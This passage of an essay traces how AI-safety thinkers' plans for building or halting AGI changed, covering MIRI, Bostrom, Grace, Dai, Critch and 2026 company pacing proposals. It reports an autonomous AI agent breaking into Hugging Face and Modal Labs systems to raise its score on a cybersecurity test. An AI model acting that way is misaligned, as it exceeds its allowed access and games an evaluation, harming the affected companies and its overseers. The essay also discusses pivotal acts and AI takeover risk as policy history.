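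Another reader thought that no foreign government would believe an American promise while Donald Trump was president. Bostrom answered that foreigners were still buying American assets and that interest on long-term government bonds was not unusually high. If people had lost faith in other American commitments but not in these, he said, that was a reason to rely on property law. This evidence is relevant but limited, because a bond investor only has to trust the United States to repay a debt, while a Chinese shareholder in AGI Corp would have to trust it to let a rival keep part of the most valuable company in history. Bostrom himself notes that a government committee can already block foreign investments in sensitive firms.

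Others asked what good the model would do if nobody could solve alignment in time. Bostrom agreed that it was not meant for people who wanted to stop AGI completely. He thought somebody was more likely to align AI than governments were to shut it down. A host government could still order its own companies to pause, but companies elsewhere wouldn't have to obey.

### How far Bostrom moved

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wanted collaboration to start early and the benefits to go to everybody. He still held the second aim when he wrote *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* with Dafoe and Flynn (2018). They imagined a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, and argued that she should get a fair share of the benefits because she would share the risk of superintelligence without having agreed to it.

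In the 2025 model she has no automatic claim to anything. She might gain if her government or a charity buys shares for her, or if rich countries choose to share their tax revenue. Bostrom also leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several, although in 2014 he stressed the dangers of a race. He now weighs those dangers against the faster progress and lower prices that competition brings.

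His reasons are mostly practical. A treaty takes years to agree, and AGI might arrive first. The United Nations' 2024 proposals went little further than a scientific panel, training programmes and better coordination. An international staff would be hard to protect from spies, and a joint laboratory might be too slow to keep up with companies. He also thinks the United States and China are very unlikely to both close their own projects in favour of a shared one. If they were willing to do that, he suggests, they might also be willing to let a single widely owned company go ahead.

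Some of this was already in Bostrom's earlier work. A company could adopt his common good principle of 2014. In 2018, he and his colleagues wrote that people who dislike sudden shifts of wealth and power should want continuity through the arrival of superintelligence. Protecting existing property rights is one way to provide that continuity. They also looked for policies that people with very different interests could support.

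Bostrom doesn't discuss his 2014 position in the paper, so he doesn't say whether or when he changed his mind. He still says we should favour a wise project of all humanity whenever there is a chance of one. That fits a change in what he thinks is achievable better than a change in what he would like. In 2014 he was describing how collaboration could work, and there was little industry to object. By 2025 the companies existed, and he was looking for an arrangement that they and their investors would accept. He wrote that he held the proposal without great conviction and could easily imagine coming to favour another.

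## 2017 to 2026: From building it safely to not building it yet

MacAskill and Bostrom disagree about who should own AGI, but both of their proposals involve building it. MIRI, which set out in 2000 to build AGI, had concluded by 2024 that nobody should build it yet. MIRI regularly explained its plans to donors in writing, so its change of mind is easier to follow than most.

### The project MIRI wanted in 2017

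In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff wrote that AGI was likely to come sooner than they had thought, partly because AI research was attracting more money. That December, MIRI (2017) told its donors how things might still go well, working backwards from a good outcome. In its view, humanity needs a long, stable period in which to decide what it wants from the future. Before that, someone has to end the "acute risk period", when one careless developer could destroy the world. Ending it probably takes a technology that doesn't exist yet, and the quickest way to invent that technology is with an early AGI that does a few scientific and engineering tasks. This AGI should have only the abilities it needs for those tasks, because each extra ability makes it harder to align.

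MIRI called a developer fit to build such a system a "strategically adequate project". It thought anything from a small start-up to a multinational collaboration might develop AGI, but no existing project was adequate. It planned to help by sharing its alignment findings with the leading developers. So in 2017 MIRI cared more about a developer's qualities than about what kind of institution it was.

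A month earlier, an AI researcher had asked Yudkowsky what a good project would look like. His reply, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which MIRI published in 2022, set a high standard.

| Quality | What Yudkowsky considered adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Every board member understands the danger, and the technical leaders may prepare to erase the AI in case the board tries to publish it |
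| Secrecy | Everyone agrees to it, and people learn only what their own work requires |
| Security | No major government could quietly steal the code |
| Commitment to the common good | The leaders' long-term aim is something like coherent extrapolated volition, and until then they put not harming humanity first |
| Understanding of alignment | The technical lead can invent new safety measures and has almost unlimited influence in the organisation |
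| Resources | A two-year lead over everybody else |

He thought DeepMind came closest to having adequate resources. He wrote that it might be possible to save the Earth if DeepMind set up a secret, secure group with trustworthy leaders and a real understanding of alignment. He blamed Musk for starting "an openness fad and an arms race" just as Hassabis was trying to get far enough ahead. OpenAI seemed further from adequate to him, and with enough money he would have taken the researchers there who passed his screening and founded a new organisation. Anthropic's founders did leave OpenAI to start a new organisation about three years later.

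The test is hard for outsiders to use. Yudkowsky believed that people who don't understand alignment deeply can't recognise who does, so starting a good project would in practice mean trusting him, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, or possibly Paul Christiano. A government or donor who didn't already trust them had no way to check whether they understood alignment well enough.

An adequate project would use its AGI for a pivotal act, a single large action that stops others from building dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky expected the people running the project to keep a veto over every later use of superhuman AI, because their limited system could not defend the world against an unrestricted superintelligence. In 2001 he had thought the builders' political opinions hardly mattered, since a Friendly AI would make the decisions. Now the builders would make them, and he thought some mistakes, such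 as denying rights to minds that run on computers, could be worse than extinction.

He also considered a single global project that could spend an extra ten years or more on alignment, but called it "unrealistic". He advised against trying to create one because he thought it would have untrustworthy leaders and become another dangerous competitor. His objection was political, since he thought a wiser civilisation would create such a project.

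### The research fails

Neural networks learn mostly by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a system's internal numbers to improve its answers. The resulting systems are hard to understand. From 2017, MIRI looked for another foundation for AI that would make systems easier to understand and align. In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, but progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive.

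MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year. It held no formal winter fundraiser because it had plenty of financial support and no settled plan. The possible new strategies it listed were all kinds of alignment research, so MIRI did not immediately respond to the failure by campaigning for a halt.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, explains why he thought no builder was likely to succeed. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first failure with a sufficiently powerful AI. A careful developer couldn't avoid the problem by building a weak AI, because a careless one would soon build a strong one. The careful developer would have to use its AI to prevent that, which Yudkowsky called a pivotal act. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said he wasn't advocating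 this, but used it to show how powerful the AI would have to be. An AI that powerful would be dangerous to its makers too. By then he was willing to accept an AGI that could perform a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

He also rejected simply not building AGI. He wrote that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to, so restraint by the leaders would only cause a delay. He allowed one exception, a worldwide halt to all progress in hardware and software. In 2022 he mentioned it only to show how much a halt would require, but less than a year later he asked governments for something close to it.

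### Who may stop the others?

Some people took the idea of a pivotal act to mean that the first company with a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had met at least a dozen who were serious about this. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he argued that the plan would do harm long before anyone had an AGI. The company would have to hire people who were comfortable with sabotage, and they might come to distrust one another. Fear would make its rivals hurry and take more risks.

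Critch agreed that humanity should be able to destroy the hardware of a runaway AI, but he didn't want AI companies to plan it. He suggested that they show influential outsiders what their systems could do, so that those outsiders would help regulate AI. One reader replied that it is no use calling something the United Nations' job if nobody can get the United Nations to care. This reader thought the main disagreement was over whether governments can be persuaded, because people who think they can rarely want a company to act alone.

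*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) described a scenario in which many states and companies each install part of a network that could disable machines running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control the network and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank that such plans are scary. He was right that dividing the work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion, but governments using force under a treaty is very different from a company using it with an AI.

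### Katja Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thought her colleagues had been far too quick to dismiss political efforts to stop dangerous AI. In a December 2022 essay, she imagined them spending fifteen years trying to build a godlike, perfectly good AI and then giving up. When someone suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they reply that they may be arrogant but they aren't delusional. She wanted them to be as ambitious about politics as they had been about alignment.

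Many AI safety thinkers believed that people eventually build every valuable technology. Grace disagreed, and listed technologies that people had held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She also pointed out that coordination doesn't always require a treaty, since people everywhere avoid eating sand because they know it's bad for them. If AI is likely to kill the people who build it, she argued, spreading that knowledge might do much to stop them.

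She used a game to answer the fear of losing an arms race. Each of two players has 10 units of wealth and can spend 1 to build AI. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. If only one builds and there is no disaster, the builder takes the other's 10 units. The table shows a player's average result.

| | The other player builds | The other player waits |
|---|---|---|
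| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You wait | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so if both expect restraint, neither has a reason to build. This changes if the danger is low enough. If p is the chance of disaster, building alone is worth an average of 9(1 − p) − 11p, or 9 − 20p. That is above zero when p is below 45%, and then each player should build regardless of what the other does. Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction at only 5% to 10%, which seems to count against her argument. But in her game, a disaster is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If it is ten times worse, the threshold falls to about 8%. Grace said that her numbers were made up, and that her point was only that nobody should assume the world is in an ordinary arms race.

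Alexander worried about losing friends in AI companies. Grace replied that many of those friends were worried about AI too, and that nobody has a moral right to endanger the world undisturbed. Others thought politicians understood too little to regulate AI, much as Yudkowsky had told Hibbard in 2003. But regulators need much less expertise to delay AI than to make it safe, and Grace pointed out that they routinely slow down things they don't understand.

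Grace tentatively concluded that people should try to slow some AI research, including by halting particular kinds of work until somebody could show that they were safe. She had been arguing about the subject for months by the time her essay appeared, three weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the launch doesn't explain her view. It probably helps explain why so many more people were soon willing to listen.

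### MIRI asks governments to stop everyone

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't do so quickly. Thousands of people signed it, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. None of the leading companies paused, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

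Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, in *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. In January 2024 MIRI announced that its first objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Alignment research came third, after policy and public communication.

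Some of MIRI's reasons were technical. It was disappointed with its own research and thought most other alignment research avoided the hardest problems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made it seem more likely that AGI would need few further discoveries. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI.

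The other reasons were political. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. Hinton and Bengio had spoken publicly about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. At the start of the year, MIRI had not expected this much interest.

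MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives both kinds of reason, explaining that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. The order of events suggests that the political change decided what MIRI recommended. Its leaders already despaired of their own research in 2020 and of nearly everyone else's by 2022, yet they didn't campaign for a halt until the public began to listen. The evidence is better here than for most changes of mind in this field, because the same people gave their reasons before and after. However, they also had another motive, since their main research had failed and the institute needed other work.

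MIRI thought political efforts were "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan was worse. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI would do more good with research that helped regulators and influenced AI companies. A reader predicted that MIRI would fail at politics while discouraging people from technical work that might have solved the problem.

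MIRI meant the halt to be temporary, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky wanted people to find ways to make humans more intelligent first, then leave alignment to those smarter humans. Some of MIRI's supporters went further and hoped superintelligence would never be built.

In May 2024, MIRI said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Weeks later, Aschenbrenner called for an American project to build AGI. Bensinger replied that the United States should instead lead an international alliance to halt the technology, as Harlan (2024) reports in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*.

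### Different kinds of "no"

By the end of 2025, opponents of building had published several proposals, which differ a good deal in what they would forbid.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) | AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Until people know how to keep it under control |
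| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) | Superintelligence, and unmonitored clusters of more than eight of 2024's best chips | Indefinitely |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Superintelligence | Until two conditions are met |
| MIRI's draft treaty (November 2025) | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Until development can go ahead without the danger |

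Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wanted companies to keep making powerful tools that people direct. Yudkowsky and Soares brought MIRI's case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that no one should build superintelligence with today's methods, not even a careful company or a democratic government.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute also organised, is much shorter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The first condition is mainly technical, but the need for public buy-in is political and would remain even if scientists solved alignment. This second condition addresses Hibbard's concern from 2003 about the consent of everyone else.

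The Statement on Superintelligence's brevity helped attract signatories as different as Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how much public support is enough, or who should build superintelligence once its proposed ban ends. It also doesn't forbid AGI, so a signatory could consistently support a company building AGI but stopping short of superintelligence.

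MIRI's draft treaty is far more detailed. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, inspect how their owners used them and ban dangerous research. Its limit on training is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's plan. That would rule out training a new model as large as GPT-4, though people could keep using existing ones. Twenty-two years after Yudkowsky's argument with Hibbard, his institute was relying on chip controls and inspectors, as Hibbard had.

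Unlike the consortium in the MAGIC proposal, MIRI's coalition would not build AGI itself. This removes the temptation to use the ban to get ahead, but members get no AGI in return for giving up their own projects.

### Enforcement, China and the benefits of AI

A halt has to cover everyone, and it gets harder to enforce as algorithms improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous system takes 10^27 operations to train today, and that researchers cut the requirement to a third each year. In a little over six years, somebody could train one within the treaty's limit of 10^24. This is why MIRI would restrict research as well as computing. But ideas are harder for inspectors to find than data centres or chips, and banning research would also severely limit scientific freedom. Still, even a ten-year halt would give people more time to study alignment, and Grace complained that her colleagues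 tended to treat any delay short of forever as worthless.

American politicians worry more about China. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), Scott Alexander argued that no country had won a race for electricity or the car. A few inventors got rich, but every developed country soon had the technology, and the balance of power hardly changed. He thought winning an AI race would be decisive only if AI improved itself extremely fast, in which case nobody would have time to align it. On this argument, there is no reason to race if AI is an ordinary technology, and anyone who expects an intelligence explosion should fear the AI more than China.

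Alexander makes the choice look simpler than it is. Progress might be slow enough for researchers to correct their mistakes but fast enough for a two-year lead to give one country far better weapons, as Shulman and Armstrong had feared. A government could then reasonably fear both its rival and its own AI, and a halt would help only if the government could verify that its rival had stopped too. Grace noticed that if fear of China is the only thing keeping the United States from slowing down, as is usually argued, then China can solve the problem by offering to slow down together.

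A halt would also delay cures for diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, postponing it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, an extra year of safety research would make up for that if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Whether someone should accept the delay therefore depends on how large they think the danger is and how much they think a year of research would reduce it. Grace added that narrower AI could go on helping medicine in the meantime, and all the proposals for a ban allow that.

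### The companies offer to slow down

Company leaders moved towards slower development in 2026. That summer an AI agent, acting autonomously, broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

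In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Not all the signatories wanted to slow down yet, but Leo Gao of OpenAI did. He compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and thought survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Critics accused the signatories of trying to shape regulation for their own benefit, of being naive about China, and of asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

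Amodei published two essays on the pace of AI development, the first in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The second, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. But he wanted to slow down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. He also proposed laws to set speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and to control the pace of the most advanced work.

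Amodei wrote that he would stop if he ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His position, like the Statement on Superintelligence, makes safety a condition for building AI, but it puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop. The Statement would prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it, while Amodei would have companies keep building, at a controlled speed, until somebody shows that they can't do it safely. If the evidence stays unclear, as it has for most of the past 25 years, Amodei's approach leads to superintelligence, which the Statement would still prohibit.

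Amodei also took action. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until its filters against misuse improve, and said it would wait 14 days before using each one for research into making AI more capable.

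Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and so do its rivals' large ones. A six-week delay can take away much of one company's lead while hardly slowing the industry. The delay is still better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than a signature would be. When Anthropic earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

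Altman and Brockman made a proposal of their own on the same day, The Next Web reported. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal is closer to the Statement because the developer has to prove it is ready, but the companies would agree on the limits among themselves and the public would have no veto.

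They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to cooperate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to cheat. Using it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A limit that companies can get around this way would affect how they build superintelligence more than when they build it.

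Some of their employees wanted to go further. Axios reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The report relied on insiders and can't show how many employees held each view, but it is clear that some people inside the companies wanted a halt.

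### Agreements between rivals

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", covering every leading company. Competition law makes that harder, because governments normally forbid rivals to agree to produce less. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Because Anthropic acted alone, its delay avoids this legal problem but also has little effect.

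A law would bind all American companies, whether or not they agreed among themselves, but not Chinese ones. Both Amodei's plan and MIRI's therefore eventually need the two governments to cooperate. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put that agreement in writing after the talks.

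These statements are compatible with a halt to development, a limit on its pace, or a race between two well-supervised national projects. The incident channel may prove more useful, because governments that learn to report accidents to each other are practising on a small scale the checking that any treaty would need.

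## Assumptions that were seldom examined

By the end of 2026, Amodei and MIRI disagreed about whether anyone should be building AGI, but both had plans that depended on governments. In the 2000s, hardly anybody who hoped to build AGI wanted governments involved. This view of governments was one of several assumptions that people built into their plans without much argument.

A belief counts as unexamined here if people relied on it in their plans, rarely argued for it and kept relying on it after somebody objected. This excludes mistaken beliefs that people debated. Yudkowsky was mistaken about neural networks in 2013, for example, but Steinhardt challenged him immediately and the two debated the question.

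The assumption that power will become dangerously concentrated only if one AGI project gets far ahead received less attention than the belief that the first builder of AGI would gain decisive control over everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the latter at book length, and safety thinkers have disagreed about it ever since. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that automation is enough to concentrate power dangerously. Rulers have always needed soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall, and employers have needed workers. If AI does all this work, those people lose their influence, even if several developers are equally advanced. A decisive lead makes the problem worse but isn't necessary. So having several AGI companies might prevent one kind of dictatorship without protecting most people's influence.

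### That AGI would be cheap

SIAI's plan to be the first to build AGI made sense only if a small nonprofit could afford it. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that it could, claiming that AI lacked insight more than hardware. He hardly returned to the argument, and he never turned it into a budget, even after Samantha Atkins asked where the project plans and funding were and Hibbard predicted that wealthy organisations would own the most powerful AIs. When Muehlhauser raised the problem again in 2013, Yudkowsky said he didn't think in those terms.

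The belief was more reasonable then than it looks now. As Transformer points out, less than a decade ago many academics could afford the handful of graphics processors needed to train a language model. The mistake was to expect better ideas to matter more than larger machines. Sutskever had made the same mistake in 2016, but he soon learned otherwise from OpenAI's experiments. MIRI worked mostly on mathematics, so its own research didn't reveal the error.

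Several other beliefs depended on the assumption that AGI could be built cheaply. If anybody with a few computers can build it, a ban is hopeless, regulators can't find the builders, and careful people have good reason to hurry. Nobody has found a cheap method yet, but one may exist despite the enormous cost of today's models. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote in late 2025 that superintelligence needs ideas rather than much computing power.

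### Wei Dai's case against MIRI's plan

Wei Dai, who posted on the Extropians list and later on LessWrong, objected to SIAI's plan for longer than almost anyone. In 2004 he suggested that SIAI might do more good by "putting more resources into highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI". He also wanted it to study human cognition and prepare for intelligence amplification (making people more intelligent) once the technology existed. He later proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, and trying to delay AI until they were old enough to work on it. The novelist Vernor Vinge had already described intelligence amplification in 1993 as one route to superhuman intelligence.

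Around 2013, in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Dai asked how a small team could know that its design was safe. Shulman had argued that such a team could set very high standards of proof and abandon any design that didn't meet them. Dai answered that designing a Friendly AI means taking a position on many philosophical questions, and that philosophers have fully solved almost none of the problems in their field. A powerful AI might make the team's answers permanent.

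Yudkowsky thought that such philosophical problems have short answers once people stop being confused about them. He didn't count other philosophers' failures as evidence about his own chances, because those philosophers seemed to him like "entirely different sorts of creatures". Dai replied that he was afraid Yudkowsky would solve the problems "incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that he would fail and waste his donors' money.

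Christiano doubted that anyone had to settle philosophical questions, such as what morality is, before building advanced AI. He thought people could build machines that pursue what their owners would want after thinking for longer, and that leave the owners in control and able to change course. Companies have since built very capable systems without settling what morality is, which supports his view. But none of those systems has had enough power to make its mistakes permanent, and Dai was worried about systems that would.

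Dai returned to the subject in late 2025 in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He expected defenders of MIRI's 2013 plan to say that nobody could have known how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying in case alignment was easy. He gave five reasons why the plan was bad even given what people knew then. Byrnes wrote the main reply, which he described as about 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy.

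| Dai's argument | Byrnes's reply |
|---|---|
| MIRI was inventing its own theory of what morality is and meant to build it into an AI | Any other project would do the same, at best |
| A small team could not find every hidden flaw, so launching the AI would be reckless, and never launching it would make the plan pointless | Any other project would ignore hidden flaws too |
| If the plan worked, a few people would gain power over the whole world | Key people in any other project would almost certainly be in the same position |
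| Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this, so it would have had to break widely shared ethical rules | A project that waits for the world's agreement will lose to one that doesn't |
| Anyone could have foreseen that the plan would draw others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, into the race and leave supporters of a pause short of attention and money | Publicity about superintelligence may have done this, but the plan to build a Friendly AI probably didn't |

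The second argument is the most original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design has 20 hidden flaws and that a small team has a 90% chance of finding each one. Its chance of finding them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If thousands of outside experts raised the chance for each flaw to 99.5%, the chance of finding all 20 would be about 90%. But MIRI needed secrecy and speed, so it couldn't invite thousands of experts to look.

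Dai compared this with cryptography, where researchers publish mathematical proofs that a system is secure and the whole field tries to break it. Some of those systems still turned out to be insecure years later because a proof relied on a false assumption, such as one about what an attacker could do. A commenter replied that experts do build systems that are probably secure, and that other people's overconfidence doesn't show that an expert can never know. That is true, but those experts earned their confidence by attacking one another's work in public for decades, which a secret project can't do.

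Byrnes thought that a publicly run project like CERN would follow a better ethical procedure than the MIRI of 2010 but probably get a worse result. He also doubted that producing more geniuses would help, since today's geniuses mostly don't work on alignment and have done more to advance unsafe AI. He expected that more of them would speed up research on both alignment and unsafe AI, and bring the same result sooner.

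Byrnes's reply works well against someone who wants a different builder, but less well against Dai, who wants to pause or slow AI. Byrnes believes somebody will eventually build superintelligence whatever anyone does, so he is looking for the least bad builder. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether a long pause is possible, and neither man's list of faults can show whether it is.

Another commenter, who had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, thought that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, a team that really knew how to align one might be right to go first. Dai refused to endorse even this, because people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless. OpenAI's founders could have used the commenter's argument to justify starting the company.

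Dai's case is less one-sided than the essay suggests. In 2013 he argued that if AI progress was gradual, competition would slowly wear away human values, and only a "singleton", a single authority over the whole world, could prevent this. That authority could be a world government, so he could consistently object to a small private group having such power, but he had accepted that somebody might need it. He also asks why more people didn't argue against MIRI's plan at the time, though Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei had challenged it in October 2013.

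### Whether MIRI meant to build AGI itself

Dai first wrote that MIRI's plan was to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about ten years, and as he understood it, their plan was to make progress on alignment, create a public research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI employee, remembered discussions there of pivotal acts such as melting all GPUs. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told it had to be much bigger. But she thought it was unclear how far MIRI meant to do such things itself and how far it was advising others. Dai changed his wording to "world-altering".

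Older sources support Dai on the early years. In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and that "'Someone' is us". In June 2013 Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or a "functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. He added that MIRI's new mission statement, which included the words "as necessary", was a compromise between him and Yudkowsky, and that he hoped it would never be necessary.

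Yudkowsky wanted MIRI or something very like it to build AGI, while the man running MIRI hoped to avoid that. Habryka got to know MIRI later, after its plans had changed. When he reread the old discussions, he accepted that people had seriously debated whether to build AGI.

He also gave MIRI credit for stopping. Shulman had predicted that a small team could abandon research it couldn't show to be safe, and MIRI did abandon its main research when it lost confidence in it. Dai thought the world had been lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas were nowhere near working. It is much easier to give up a design that doesn't work than one that seems to work and may have a hidden flaw.

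### That the right people would be enough

SIAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all began with founders who thought AGI would be safer in their hands than in someone else's. Yudkowsky put more weight on competence than on good intentions, but he also told Hibbard that anyone competent enough would be too wise to want anything selfish. Hibbard warned him against relying on individuals' good intentions. Fourteen years later, Sutskever and Brockman raised much the same problem with Musk and Altman.

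Critch thought this was part of a wider habit. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021), he argued that people around LessWrong had become biased towards ignoring conflicts over power. They usually studied how to align one AI with one person, and paid less attention to what happens when many people and organisations want different things from many AIs.

According to Critch, when the Singularity Institute accounted for much of the public discussion about the future of AI, influential people in the community deliberately avoided asking whose values an AI would serve. They feared the question would set companies and governments against one another. Critch sometimes avoided it himself. He quotes Yudkowsky describing the sense of common purpose before Musk got involved as "a fragile equilibrium, one that I had to fight to support", especially when somebody asked, "Friendly to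 who?"

Critch had another reason. When he brought up the danger of extinction as a graduate student between about 2010 and 2013, people would ask who got to decide how safe AI should be. He came to see this question as a way of changing the subject. By 2015 he had decided that conflicts between the people and organisations with a stake in AI were part of the danger, but when he raised this with colleagues, they reacted as if he were the one changing the subject.

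He also blamed the influence of *Politics Is the Mind-Killer*, an essay in which Yudkowsky warns that people reason badly about politics. Critch counted 32 posts that cited it and had each received at least 32 points from readers' votes. He thought the essay had led some people to ignore politics, although it doesn't tell them to.

Christiano replied that Critch was confusing research on how conflict and bargaining affect everyone's chances with attempts to shift power towards a particular side. He thought alignment researchers did a lot of that research and deliberately avoided taking sides, because they were looking for outcomes that everybody would prefer. He guessed that less than 2% of 2020 NeurIPS papers dealt with several AIs interacting, compared with 10% to 20% of the work in the alignment community.

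Critch accepted that his community did better than ordinary AI researchers. But he was comparing it with the people best at gaining power, because they will shape the future, and he thought his colleagues mostly looked down on those people's skills. Christiano's figures, which were only his impressions, don't refute this criticism. Someone can know a great deal about bargaining between AIs and still not know how to stop a chief executive from outmanoeuvring a board, as OpenAI's directors found two years later. Another reader searched LessWrong for "confidence-building measures", a standard diplomatic term for steps that reassure a rival, and found five results.

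Yudkowsky had considered who would benefit. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* aimed, among other things, to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's initial design, because the AI would serve everybody. But this works only if the AI makes the decisions. When MIRI turned to a limited AI that carries out tasks for its operators, it needed a new answer, and its main one was to choose trustworthy operators.

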